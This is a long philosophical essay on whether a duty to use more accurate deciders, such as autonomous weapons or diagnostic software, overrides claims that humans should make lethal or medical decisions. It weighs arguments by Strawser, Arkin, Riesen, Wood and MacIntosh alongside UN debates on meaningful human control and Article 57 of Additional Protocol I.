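# Whether a moral duty to use the more accurate decider overrides claims to human authority

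## The question and the terms it turns on

Machines now advise on decisions in which a mistake can kill, such as which object a missile should strike or whether a scan shows a tumour, and in a few cases they make the decision themselves. If a machine makes fewer such mistakes than the person who would otherwise decide, one view is that people have a duty to use it, and that anyone who insists on a human decision is responsible for the extra deaths. The opposing view is that some decisions belong to humans even when a human will make them less well. The military version of the dispute developed around 2010, when the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended a duty to use drones and the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could fight more lawfully than soldiers. In medicine, the same question arises over diagnostic software and the law of negligence.

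The more accurate decider is the person or machine that makes fewer wrong decisions of a given kind, with more serious mistakes counting for more. A radiologist who makes 30 mistakes, 5 fatal, can be more accurate than a program that makes 20 mistakes, 8 fatal. Human authority is the claim that a human is entitled to make a decision, whether or not that human would make it best.

### The argument and an example

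Stripped of its military or medical setting, the argument for a duty to use the machine runs as follows.

1. People must not impose wrongful harm on others when they can avoid it.
2. In decisions of a certain kind, a machine would cause less wrongful harm than the human who now decides.
3. Using the machine is feasible: it exists, it works in the conditions at hand, and people can afford it.
4. So whoever insists on the human decider imposes avoidable wrongful harm, and acts wrongly unless something else outweighs that harm.

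Suppose a human makes 1,000 decisions of one kind, such as whether to fire on a vehicle speeding towards a checkpoint, and causes 10 wrongful deaths. A wrongful death here is the killing of someone who has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed. A machine facing the same vehicles would cause 6. Human control would then lead to 4 more wrongful deaths, or one for every 250 decisions. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that human and machine stop equally many real attackers, because a machine that never fired would cause no wrongful deaths but would stop no attackers.

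Four is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many people die because of the switch. If the machine's six victims are all among the human's ten, the switch saves four people and kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. If the two have no victims in common, the switch saves ten people but kills six others who would have lived had the human stayed in charge.

Being more accurate than a human also doesn't show that a machine is good enough. Engineers work with a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality or law requires of a system. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen applies the idea to weapons, for which the level might be a maximum share of civilians among the dead in a given type of attack. If the level is 8 wrongful deaths per 1,000 decisions, the machine passes and the human fails. If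 it is 5, both fail, and the right response may be to stop making such decisions until one of them improves enough to pass.

### What could outweigh the harm

Step 4 treats the duty to avoid wrongful harm as a pro tanto duty (Latin for "to that extent"), meaning one that has weight but that other reasons can outweigh. The idea comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who used the phrase "prima facie duty". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross regretted the phrase, partly because it suggests something that only looks like a duty and may turn out not to be one. Ross meant a duty that keeps its weight even when outweighed, as a promise does when someone rightly breaks it to drive a neighbour to hospital. Strawser likewise allows other reasons to override the principle of unnecessary risk, Strawser's term for the duty of those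 who give orders not to expose people to risks the task does not require.

Ross also held that the duty not to harm people weighs more than the duty to do good, so only a large benefit can justify harming someone. At the checkpoint, the army does the killing whichever decider it chooses, so the duty not to harm applies to both options. That duty therefore doesn't help the defender of the human decider, even though the machine will kill six people in order to spare others, and on the numbers alone it favours the machine.

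A defender of human authority can answer with a right instead of a rival duty of this general kind. A claim-right is one person's right that places a duty on someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* takes the definition from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) and illustrates it with wages. An employee's claim to wages means that the employer owes the employee a duty to pay them. In the checkpoint case, the defender could say that the person in the car has a claim to have a human being, not a machine, decide whether to shoot. If this claim exists, saving four people elsewhere does not remove it, although many philosophers who believe in rights think that saving enough lives can justify infringing one.

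The driver's supposed claim to a human decision concerns how others may treat the driver. A commander's or doctor's authority is closer to what Hohfeld called a power, the ability to change what people may or must do, as a ship's captain does by ordering a sailor to scrub the deck. The distinction matters because someone could deny that commanders have any personal stake in keeping this power and still think that drivers have a claim to a human decision.

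### May, must and blame

If the premises hold and nothing outweighs the harm, one might conclude that the army may use the machine, that it must use it, or that anyone who refuses to use it is to blame. These three conclusions are easy to confuse.

"May" is the weakest of these terms. In Hohfeld's scheme, a person has a privilege to do something if they have no duty not to do it. If the army may use the machine, it breaches no duty by doing so, but is still free to keep its soldiers at the checkpoint. Those who believe that the driver has a claim to a human decision will dispute even this permission, at least until enough lives are at stake.

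"Must" turns the option into a duty, and that duty has to outweigh the reasons against it. *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the journal article behind the blog post, bases its case on two prima facie obligations, one to develop such weapons and one to deploy them. In the post, Riesen expressly declines to argue that the balance of all reasons favours their use. The unqualified claim that armies must adopt autonomous weapons therefore goes beyond Riesen's argument.

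Blame depends on what the person who refused knew, could have found out and was able to do. Suppose a defence minister rejects the machine because the best available tests showed it to be worse than soldiers. If that decision proves mistaken and people die because of it, the minister still has an excuse, but a minister who made the same mistake without ever asking for the tests does not. A minister can also be to blame without a bad outcome. One who rejects a machine out of pique when all the evidence favours it has behaved badly, even if the machine later turns out to have a fatal flaw.

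The narrower legal question is whether a doctor met the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution expected of a reasonably competent professional. A doctor can meet that standard and still lose a patient whom a machine would have saved. Apart from the law, there is also moral risk, the chance that an act that seems permissible is in fact wrong, or that someone becomes culpable through it. A minister runs that risk whether they adopt the machine or refuse it.

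### Consulting the machine, following it, or letting it decide

"Using the machine" covers arrangements that leave very different amounts to the human. A doctor who consults a program forms her own judgement and treats the output as one more piece of evidence. A doctor who follows it by default acts on the output unless she sees reason to override it, meaning to decide to act against it. If the program decides alone, no human reviews the individual case, although people still chose where to install it and when to switch it on.

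Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, draws similar lines for weapons, using the categories that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. One example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that guides itself to the target after the pilot launches it. A human-supervised weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator holds an override switch. The close-in guns that defend many warships have an automatic mode of this type. Operators turn it on when missiles arrive too fast for a human to aim at them, so the switch may be of little use at that moment. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a certain kind of radar and then destroys it, is arguably an example.

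The military categories match the medical ones only roughly, since a human can select a target without any advice from a machine. The boundaries between the military categories are also hard to draw. Horowitz points out that if a homing munition "selects" its target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. Diplomats have tried to draw a clearer line in the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts who meet under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, and adds that a weapon may fit the description even if a human sets the parameters of the target.

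In September 2026 the group's chair explained which weapons the revised wording covers, according to a United Nations transcript. If personnel pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the group of targets themselves. If they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the description still covers the weapon. At the checkpoint, a human who orders fire on "that convoy" has chosen the target, whereas an order to fire on any vehicle that behaves like a car bomb leaves the machine to choose.

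We cannot tell from the figures of 10 and 6 which arrangement is safest, because they cover only a human or a machine deciding alone. In another arrangement, the machine decides by default while an officer watches and can override it. If the officer catches 3 of the machine's 6 fatal errors and adds 1 through a mistaken override, 4 people die, fewer than under either decider alone. If the officer catches 1 and adds 4, 9 people die, 3 more than if the machine had decided alone. Anyone who argues against insisting on a human decider therefore has to compare whole arrangements and specify what the duty requires. For example, someone who rejects autonomous weapons outright can accept a duty to consult a machine before every shot without giving up any human authority.

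### Meaningful human control

Opponents of autonomous weapons usually ask for "meaningful human control", which roughly means that a human should be able to judge and stop a particular use of force. People disagree about what this requires in practice. The British campaigning organisation Article 36 put the phrase into circulation with its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), in which it asked what would count as such control over individual attacks and when control would stop being meaningful. Human Rights Watch (2016) gave a fairly strict answer, that humans should control the selection and engagement of targets in each attack, not just direct the operation as a whole. Others used the phrase without mentioning individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that it could then refer to control over weapon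 systems, their critical functions or single attacks, and urged speakers to specify which they meant.

An officer who approves every shot at the checkpoint has control under any of these definitions. If the officer instead switches the machine on for one hour, along one road, and only against vehicles, he or she controls the operation but not the individual attacks. Human Rights Watch would consider that too little control.

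Governments have agreed on looser language. The draft of December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The measures states should use to secure it include limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and making sure the weapon can be deactivated in time. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and it also requires control and human judgement, as the chair told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. States that accepted the wording continued to disagree about what it requires. Turkey had already stated on record that it does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. At the preparatory meeting, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, while Austria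 maintained that humans must always remain in control.

The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). It gave the experts two more years of drafting, and the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

People can want such control for two different reasons. One is to ensure that weapons comply with international law, including the rules that protect civilians, which is the purpose stated in the experts' draft. Someone who values control only for this reason should give it up wherever a machine would comply better without it, so they dispute only premise 2. Others think the target is owed a human decision, whatever the results. They can accept premise 2 entirely, because their disagreement is about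 what may outweigh the four lives, which better accuracy figures will not settle.

### Why war and medicine are the test cases

Soldiers and doctors both make many similar decisions in which errors are serious and, at least in principle, countable, so deciders can be compared. But the two fields differ in ways that change the argument, so a conclusion about one does not automatically apply to the other.

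Consent, in Hohfeld's terms, is the use of a power over one's own claims. For example, a householder who invites a neighbour in waives the claim that the neighbour stay out. A patient can likewise accept a machine's diagnosis, or ask for a human doctor and knowingly take the higher risk, but nobody asks a bystander near a checkpoint for consent. When a competent patient insists on a human, the added risk falls mostly on the patient, whereas a commander who insists on one imposes that risk on strangers. Those strangers have not agreed to the machine either, so the absence of consent does not by itself favour either decider. Consent is also a problem in some medical cases, such as when a patient is unconscious or a hospital must choose one system for everybody.

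A soldier in doubt can often hold fire, so the choice between 10 wrongful deaths and 6 leaves out an option in which the army wrongfully kills no one. The car may carry a bomb, so holding fire could mean failing to protect people. But on Ross's ranking, that failure generally weighs less than killing an innocent driver.

Doctors have no equivalent of holding fire, because a doctor who passes over a shadow on a scan sends the patient home untreated, and the missed illness is itself a harm. A doctor also owes a patient more than a passer-by owes a stranger. Taking on a patient is something like making a promise, and Ross thought that promises generally weigh more than the broader duty to do good. Since the disease causes the death, the medical counterpart of a wrongful death is one that a correct diagnosis would have prevented. At the checkpoint, false alarms kill innocent people, but in the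 clinic they more often lead to needless biopsies, and the deaths come from the cases that the decider missed.

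## The argument that armies must use more precise autonomous weapons

The military argument for machines began with the safety of pilots. Bradley Strawser's paper "Moral Predators" (2010) concerned drones remotely flown by humans, and argued that an army with a just cause must not endanger pilots needlessly. Later writers applied the argument to autonomous weapons and extended it from protecting soldiers to protecting the civilians whom soldiers wrongly kill.

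### Sparing soldiers unnecessary risk

*Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes Strawser's wording of the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, anyone who orders someone else to pursue a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose the subordinate to potentially lethal risk. Such a risk is allowed only if it helps to achieve the goal in some way that no safer means could.

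Suppose an air force has good reason to destroy an ammunition depot. A piloted aircraft and a drone would do it equally well, but the pilot would have a 1 in 500 chance of dying. That risk achieves nothing, so the commander must send the drone. If the pilot could see something that the drone's camera would miss, such as a family sheltering behind the depot, the risk would serve a purpose and the principle would no longer forbid it.

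Strawser's duty to use drones therefore applies only if the action is just and switching to drones would not significantly reduce the army's capability. An aggressor can't appeal to it. It also isn't a duty to use the more accurate decider, since a drone that is only as capable as the crewed aircraft already meets the capability condition. The clause about making the world worse covers harm to civilians, and would rule out a weapon that protected the pilot by killing more people on the ground.

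Before drones, a real worry was that armies would protect their own soldiers by putting civilians in more danger. The political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some danger to spare civilians. In the 1999 Kosovo war, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody, and the military ethicist Martin Cook remarked that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk. A drone can fly low and slowly without endangering a pilot. Olsthoorn thinks that rejecting drones because they are riskless may mean accepting more danger for both aircrew and local people "just to prove your valor".

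But Olsthoorn points out that governments also send drones where they would not have sent a pilot. In those cases, the right comparison is with no strike, which would kill fewer civilians. The *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* similarly says that remote weapons make targeted killing safer and politically easier to accept. According to a blogger's *Review of Strawser’s "Moral Predators"* (2024), Strawser replied to such worries that they concern policy and not the technology. This is a fair defence of drones, but it limits the duty to strikes that would have been justified anyway.

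Strawser resisted the inference that a principle favouring drones over pilots must also favour autonomous weapons over drones. According to the review, he recommended banning autonomous weapons while continuing to develop drones, and saw no reason why one must lead to the other. He also thought that the principled objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the principle. They might override it here because a drone operator in Nevada is already out of the enemy's reach, so autonomy adds little physical protection. By 2015 Strawser and two colleagues had developed their own objection, that machines cannot act for moral reasons, but they allowed that it could be outweighed if the weapons were significantly better morally than soldiers.

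Erich Riesen thinks Strawser made autonomous weapons too easy to reject by counting only the risk of death. Soldiers also come home with depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. Riesen's extended principle, set out on the Blog of the APA, is that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary moral, psychological or lethal risk. Drone crews face psychological risk too. Olsthoorn cites Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper crews and found they may be less detached from the people below than the crew of a low-flying jet.

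Riesen's argument requires only that autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems do on average. This makes it easier to defend than an argument that depends on superhuman accuracy, but it also means that the weapons benefit only the army's own people, not civilians.

Riesen supports the claim about moral risk with a thought experiment. During a just war, the US military finds a high-level terrorist in a house with two other important targets and three civilians. A drone strike is the only option, and the military will lose track of the targets if they leave, but it has no reason to think they are an active threat to the United States. Either a senior commander decides alone, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four senior commanders takes a blind vote. Riesen stipulates that the commander and the panel are equally likely to decide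 correctly. He still considers the panel better because eleven people would share the culpability if the strike were wrong.

Riesen proposes that dividing culpability among several people makes it less bad overall, even if the total amount is the same. Riesen compares culpability to pain, which becomes disproportionately worse as it intensifies, so it is better for 100 people to feel 1 unit each than for one person to feel 100. If the badness of culpability grows with the square of the amount, for instance, a commander who bears 11 units suffers a harm of 121, whereas eleven panel members with 1 unit each suffer a total of 11.

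This works only if sharing a decision divides the blame for it, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. When ten people plan and carry out a murder, courts don't give each of them a tenth of the sentence. If everyone who votes for a wrongful strike bears the commander's full 11 units, a bare majority of six multiplies the harm by six. Sharing may well lighten feelings of guilt, but those feelings belong under psychological risk, which Riesen has already counted.

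The panel is also an odd model for an autonomous weapon because it adds human judgement, which the weapon would remove. All eleven members consider this house and these civilians. An army worried about its commanders' consciences could convene panels for drone strikes when there was time, without buying autonomous weapons.

Riesen thinks the two are alike in that many people share responsibility, since a weapon's designers, testers and regulators would answer for its mistakes. But a design flaw is repeated in every copy of the weapon. Suppose an army makes 100,000 checkpoint decisions, at the rates of 10 wrongful deaths per 1,000 decisions for humans and 6 for the machine. If 1,000 soldiers make the decisions, 1,000 people die, an average of one per soldier. If machines make them, 600 people die, and if 100 designers and officials are responsible, each answers for six. Squaring each person's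 share and adding the results gives 1,000 for the soldiers and 3,600 for the designers and officials, so on this version of Riesen's assumption the machine distributes culpability worse. Riesen could say that careful designers are not culpable for deaths within a reasonable tolerance level. That seems right, but then a careful soldier who makes an honest mistake isn't culpable either.

Riesen's better argument, which doesn't depend on calculation, is that young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of wars that other people choose, and autonomous weapons would shift some of it to governments and arms companies. Someone can accept this as a reason to use the weapons and still doubt that it outweighs a target's claim to a human decision, if targets have such a claim. Relieving an army's own soldiers seems a weak reason to override a stranger's right.

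### Sparing civilians

Concerned about the people soldiers wrongly kill, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than humans do. If so, using them would save innocent lives and might be a "moral imperative". He compares this with the position of Human Rights Watch, which had called using precision-guided munitions in cities a moral imperative but wanted to ban autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether they would protect civilians better.

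Arkin's most persuasive reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake may have to decide before the man can shoot. A robot can wait or move closer, and if it waits too long, the army loses a machine. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine information faster than people can. They would feel no anger or fear, and they need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record and report abuses, which might deter them.

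Several of these advantages don't depend on autonomy. A remote-controlled robot is just as expendable, can carry the same sensors and can film the same abuses. Autonomy adds speed and removes an operator who might be angry or mistaken. Even removing the operator isn't guaranteed to help, because programmers and training data can give a machine biases of its own.

Arkin bases his low opinion of human conduct partly on a survey of American troops in Iraq, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines anonymously and, for the first time in the series, asked about battlefield ethics. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. According to Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, 17% of each group thought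 that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, gives further figures from the same survey. About 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted to harming non-combatants unnecessarily. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels.

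These answers are alarming, but they are limited evidence about wrongful deaths. Respondents may have concealed their own abuses, which would make the true figures worse. However, HuffPost reported that officials said they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat, so the answers probably don't represent the whole force. Above all, the figure for mistreatment, which 10% of respondents admitted to, does not cover killing. Sara Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, a report for the military's own press service, explains that mistreatment meant stealing from non-combatants, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them. The acting Army surgeon general, Gale Pollock, credited good leadership with keeping troops from acting on hostile thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with 10% admitting to mistreatment.

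The survey supports Arkin's view that anger and stress are associated with worse behaviour. It doesn't show how many wrongful deaths they cause, or how many result from honest mistakes about who is a threat. There was also no machine to compare with the soldiers. Arkin's laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he described the work as "baby-steps".

Arkin's recommendations are much more cautious than the phrase "moral imperative" might suggest. Arkin (2015) supported a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons until researchers could establish whether they would protect civilians, and was "not averse" to a ban if they could not. Even if the weapons were permitted, Arkin would confine them to wars between states and to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone. Arkin would not use them in counterinsurgencies,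 where civilians are more likely to be present. The weapons would work alongside soldiers, and humans could override them during operation. Arkin would therefore not yet use the machine at the checkpoint, and might never do so if the war were an insurgency.

Arkin's standard is also open to question. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* endorses a version that requires a machine to perform better than the average human soldier, but not to be morally perfect. But an army choosing between machines and soldiers can also improve its soldiers. It could train them better, withdraw exhausted units or, as Arkin suggests, give soldiers software that advises them on ethical questions. A machine that outperforms the average soldier of 2006 might not outperform a rested soldier with such software.

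A second problem is that Arkin measures success by compliance with the law. *Handle With Care* (2023) warns that even weapons that comply perfectly could commit morally wrongful killing on a massive scale. The laws of war apply equally to both sides, so an aggressor's robots could legally kill thousands of soldiers who were only defending their country. These laws also permit attacks that foreseeably kill some civilians, provided the number is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. A weapon can therefore follow the law more closely than a human without reducing wrongful deaths as much as its compliance record implies.

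If its factual premise comes true, Arkin's argument gives armies a duty to save lives. Hunter Cantrell argues that civilians could demand this as a right. If autonomous weapons come to choose targets more discriminately and respond to threats more proportionately than soldiers do, innocent people on the battlefield have a claim-right against combatants on both sides that the weapons be used instead of soldiers. Cantrell's duty therefore binds the aggressor too, while Strawser's binds only those acting justly. Including the aggressor makes sense, because a civilian's right not to be shot doesn't depend on which army is shooting.

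Cantrell's argument also changes the dispute over human authority. If civilians have a right to the safer decider, that right conflicts with the driver's supposed claim to a human decision. Anyone who relies on the driver's claim then has to explain why a right to be judged by a human outweighs a right not to face an avoidable risk of wrongful death.

Both of Cantrell's conditions matter. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint shoot 10 innocent drivers per 1,000 decisions and kill no bystanders. A machine attacks only 6 innocent drivers but uses explosives that kill 8 bystanders, for a total of 14. The machine is better at telling attackers from civilians but worse for civilians overall, and it fails Cantrell's second condition. But that condition can also exclude too much. If soldiers kill 10 innocent drivers and 2 bystanders, and a machine kills 2 innocent drivers and 3 bystanders, the machine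 causes 5 deaths instead of 12 and is clearly the more accurate decider. Yet if proportionality means fewer bystander deaths, Cantrell's right doesn't apply, because the machine kills one more bystander than the soldiers do.

It is less clear who holds the right. If the machine kills different people from those soldiers would have shot, some of its victims could complain that the switch killed them. The best answer is that nobody knows in advance who will be unlucky, and everyone who uses the road would choose a risk of 6 in 1,000 over one of 10 in 1,000. That answer works when the risk falls for everybody, but it fails for a farmer if the machine mistakes farm tools for weapons so often that his risk rises while the average falls. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) therefore makes the fair redistribution of risk the crucial moral test.

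### Control at the last moment

Opponents might accept that civilians have such a right and still want a human to make the final decision on each attack. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that the moment before a weapon strikes is the last chance to reconsider, and that leaving this decision to a machine abdicates moral and legal responsibility for the death. A familiar comparison is the last phone call to a state governor who could stop an execution.

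The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, denies that a human must always have this last chance. He says we would pick a good robot that would kill only the deserving over a bad human who would kill someone undeserving. In his view, what matters is "meaningful moral control", by which he means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

The comparison is too easy, since it sets a bad human against a good robot. It shows that human control does not outweigh every other consideration, but someone could agree and still think that it has some value. They could also ask who checks that morality is in control. Presumably people do, when they test and approve the weapon, so MacIntosh's view moves human judgement to an earlier stage instead of eliminating it.

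MacIntosh's cases against last-moment reconsideration are more useful, because they show how reconsidering can lead to worse outcomes. He assumes a decider with good aims who maximises moral expected utility. For each option, the decider multiplies the moral value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. Sometimes that option is to launch a weapon and not reconsider.

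In one such case, a commander planning an attack may see the facts and the moral stakes most clearly before launch, and may expect confusion or temptation later. Suppose staff have spent three days confirming that a building is an empty missile factory. Once the attack is under way, the commander may receive many contradictory reports and be tempted to call off the attack just to end the strain. If the commander foresaw all this and still judged that the attack should go ahead, the strain is not a new reason to stop.

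Requiring every weapon to be recallable could also kill more people than it saves. A commander can recall a weapon in flight only if it accepts a signal, and the enemy may learn to imitate that signal and hijack the weapon. If a recall link prevented 2 wrongful deaths per 1,000 missions but let the enemy divert one weapon per 1,000 missions into a crowd, killing 5 people, the requirement would cause a net 3 deaths per 1,000 missions. A well-protected link could easily prevent more deaths than it caused.

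MacIntosh accepts that commanders have good grounds to reconsider an attack if they learn after launch that it will kill many more people than they predicted. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work suggests a harder objection, that facing an act can teach someone that it is worse than they thought. MacIntosh replies that people can often learn this afterwards, by watching film of the attack or interviewing witnesses and relatives. That may improve the next decision, but it comes too late to save those killed in the attack.

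Both cases also fit some attacks much better than others. A factory doesn't move, so three days of study may well be a better basis for the decision than a last glance. At the checkpoint, the most important facts, such as a child's face at the window, appear in the final seconds. MacIntosh would reply that the machine should do the reconsidering if it notices such things more reliably than a tired soldier. This is consistent, but the argument then depends again on whether the machine is more accurate. The cases refute a rule that a human must always make the final decision, but they don't establish how often a human should.

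### Whether the machine needs to kill

Nathan Wood grants Arkin's claims that robots see better, think faster and shoot more accurately than soldiers, and have no concern for their own survival, but he argues that such robots should not be lethal. An army wins by putting enemy soldiers out of action, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, whether dead, wounded or captured. A frightened soldier may have no safe way to put an enemy out of action except killing. A robot with superhuman aim could shoot to disable, or get close enough to take the enemy's rifle away. If disabling enemy soldiers works as well as killing them, then killing is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

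Wood finds the same idea in law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had already condemned arms that make death inevitable when disabling the enemy would be enough. These rules restrict weapons, and Wood insists that a robot is a weapon, not a kind of soldier. A soldier who aims at an enemy's heart does not make the rifle unlawful, but where an autonomous weapon aims is part of its design, so programming it to aim for the heart could make the weapon itself unlawful. The Protocol also requires states to review new weapons for compliance, and Wood concludes that a state wanting a lethal version must first show that it needs one. A separate duty to take precautions in attack protects civilians in particular.

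Wood adds two more reasons that apply in a counterinsurgency. First, the machine is more likely to mistake a civilian for an insurgent, and wounding a civilian is less terrible than killing one. Second, if a state regards insurgents as criminals, it should try to arrest and prosecute them, as police do when they raid a gang's hideout.

The argument is powerful in the checkpoint case. The machine could block the road itself or shoot out the car's engine, and if a bomb went off, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier. If this stopped attackers as reliably as shooting the driver, it would prevent most of the 6 wrongful deaths per 1,000 decisions. The army could then hardly justify using a lethal machine on the grounds that soldiers would have wrongly killed 10.

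Wood accepts that killing will sometimes be necessary. He proposes that the robot then ask a human for permission, which makes it briefly semi-autonomous. If nobody answers in time, it can still act, but only in ways it predicts will not kill. The same rule applies to drones armed with missiles, which cannot be used non-lethally. A human could authorise the missile, or the army could replace the drone with small aircraft carrying light firearms, whose bullets cost cents while a Hellfire missile costs about $117,000.

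The weakest part of this proposal is how it handles permission. To preserve speed, Wood allows an operator to give blanket permission when enemy aircraft or weapons first appear, after which the machine may use whatever force it judges appropriate. This falls short of the control over each attack that Human Rights Watch demands, and it hardly amounts to a human decision about the target. Where operators often give blanket permission, Wood's non-lethal weapon becomes a lethal autonomous weapon with an added authorisation step.

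Wood would have the robot aim at the leg or lower torso, but bullets there can sever large blood vessels, and a wounded man can still detonate a bomb. Wood admits that some wounds will be fatal, and that the objection to lethal weapons fails if they turn out to be significantly more effective, but he denies that armies may simply assume they are. I would put more weight on robots that block, disarm or disable vehicles, because they rely less on where a bullet goes than robots that shoot people carefully.

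Riesen also argues that armies must use non-lethal means when these achieve the objective without unnecessary risk to soldiers. Non-lethal means rarely meet this condition when human troops use them, but a robot can take the risk, so armies have strong reason to develop robots that can fight non-lethally. Riesen and Wood agree up to this point, and both borrow from John Canning, an engineer who imagined a "dream machine" that would attack weapons instead of the people holding them. Riesen counts the prospect of such robots as a reason not to ban autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, while Wood thinks it removes the justification for making them lethal.

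Wood has the stronger argument. The prospect of non-lethal robots is a good reason to reject a ban that would prevent their development, but it does not support lethal ones. Riesen also concedes that the argument applies equally to remote-controlled vehicles, whose operators are just as safe physically. His preference for autonomy must therefore rest on the psychological and moral risks to the operator. Those risks shrink if the operator is disarming people instead of killing them, so as non-lethal weapons become more successful, Riesen's extended principle adds less to the case for removing the operator.

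A strong pro tanto duty remains to develop machines that can take risks on civilians' behalf, and to use them when they protect civilians better than soldiers do. That duty supports lethal autonomy only where killing is necessary and waiting for a human would lead to more innocent deaths than it prevented. Wood's objection largely does not apply to guns that defend a ship against missiles, because they usually target objects rather than people. Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged.

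Attacks on people are harder to justify. Wood admits that a robot that holds back when no human answers may let civilians or friendly troops die. He expects non-lethal machines to cause far fewer deaths on average, but gives no figures. If he were wrong about a particular mission, such as one in which the enemy jams every radio while gunmen are killing hostages, the argument for letting the machine kill would apply again.

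## Whether the law of war requires the more accurate weapon

The law of war limits an attacker's choice of weapon when civilians are at risk, mainly through Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats the article's rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

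### The duty to take precautions

Under Article 57, armies must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing "means and methods of attack" to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, they must call off the attack.

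"Means" are weapons, and "methods" are ways of using them. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, gives an example of a method from the 1991 Gulf War. Pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb dropped too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses.

The duty to minimise harm applies even when an attack is proportionate. If an attack could lawfully kill 8 civilians, but a different fuse would reduce that to 3 with no military disadvantage, the attacker must use that fuse.

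"Incidental" harm usually means harm to people near a target, but the soldiers at the checkpoint shoot at the innocent driver deliberately, because they have mistaken the driver for an attacker. Quéguiner counts victims of mistaken identification as collateral casualties too, but the duty to verify covers them more directly. That weakens the legal case for autonomy, because a machine that recognises car bombs better than soldiers do can help verify a target without firing at it. An army could meet its duty by having the machine advise and a soldier decide. Anyone who derives a duty to use an autonomous weapon from Article 57 has to show that removing the soldier would reduce mistakes further.

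### What counts as feasible

"Feasible" roughly means practically possible in the circumstances, but states have disagreed about which circumstances count. When Britain signed the Protocol, it counted circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. As Quéguiner explains, this seemed to let armies put their own interests ahead of civilians. When Britain ratified it, it added humanitarian considerations, and Belgium, Italy and Spain adopted the same interpretation. On that reading, a commander can't reject a safer weapon merely because it is inconvenient, but needn't use one that would make the attack fail.

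Commanders also choose only from the weapons they have. The duty to verify targets, for instance, obliges an army to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available, but it doesn't oblige a state to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment.

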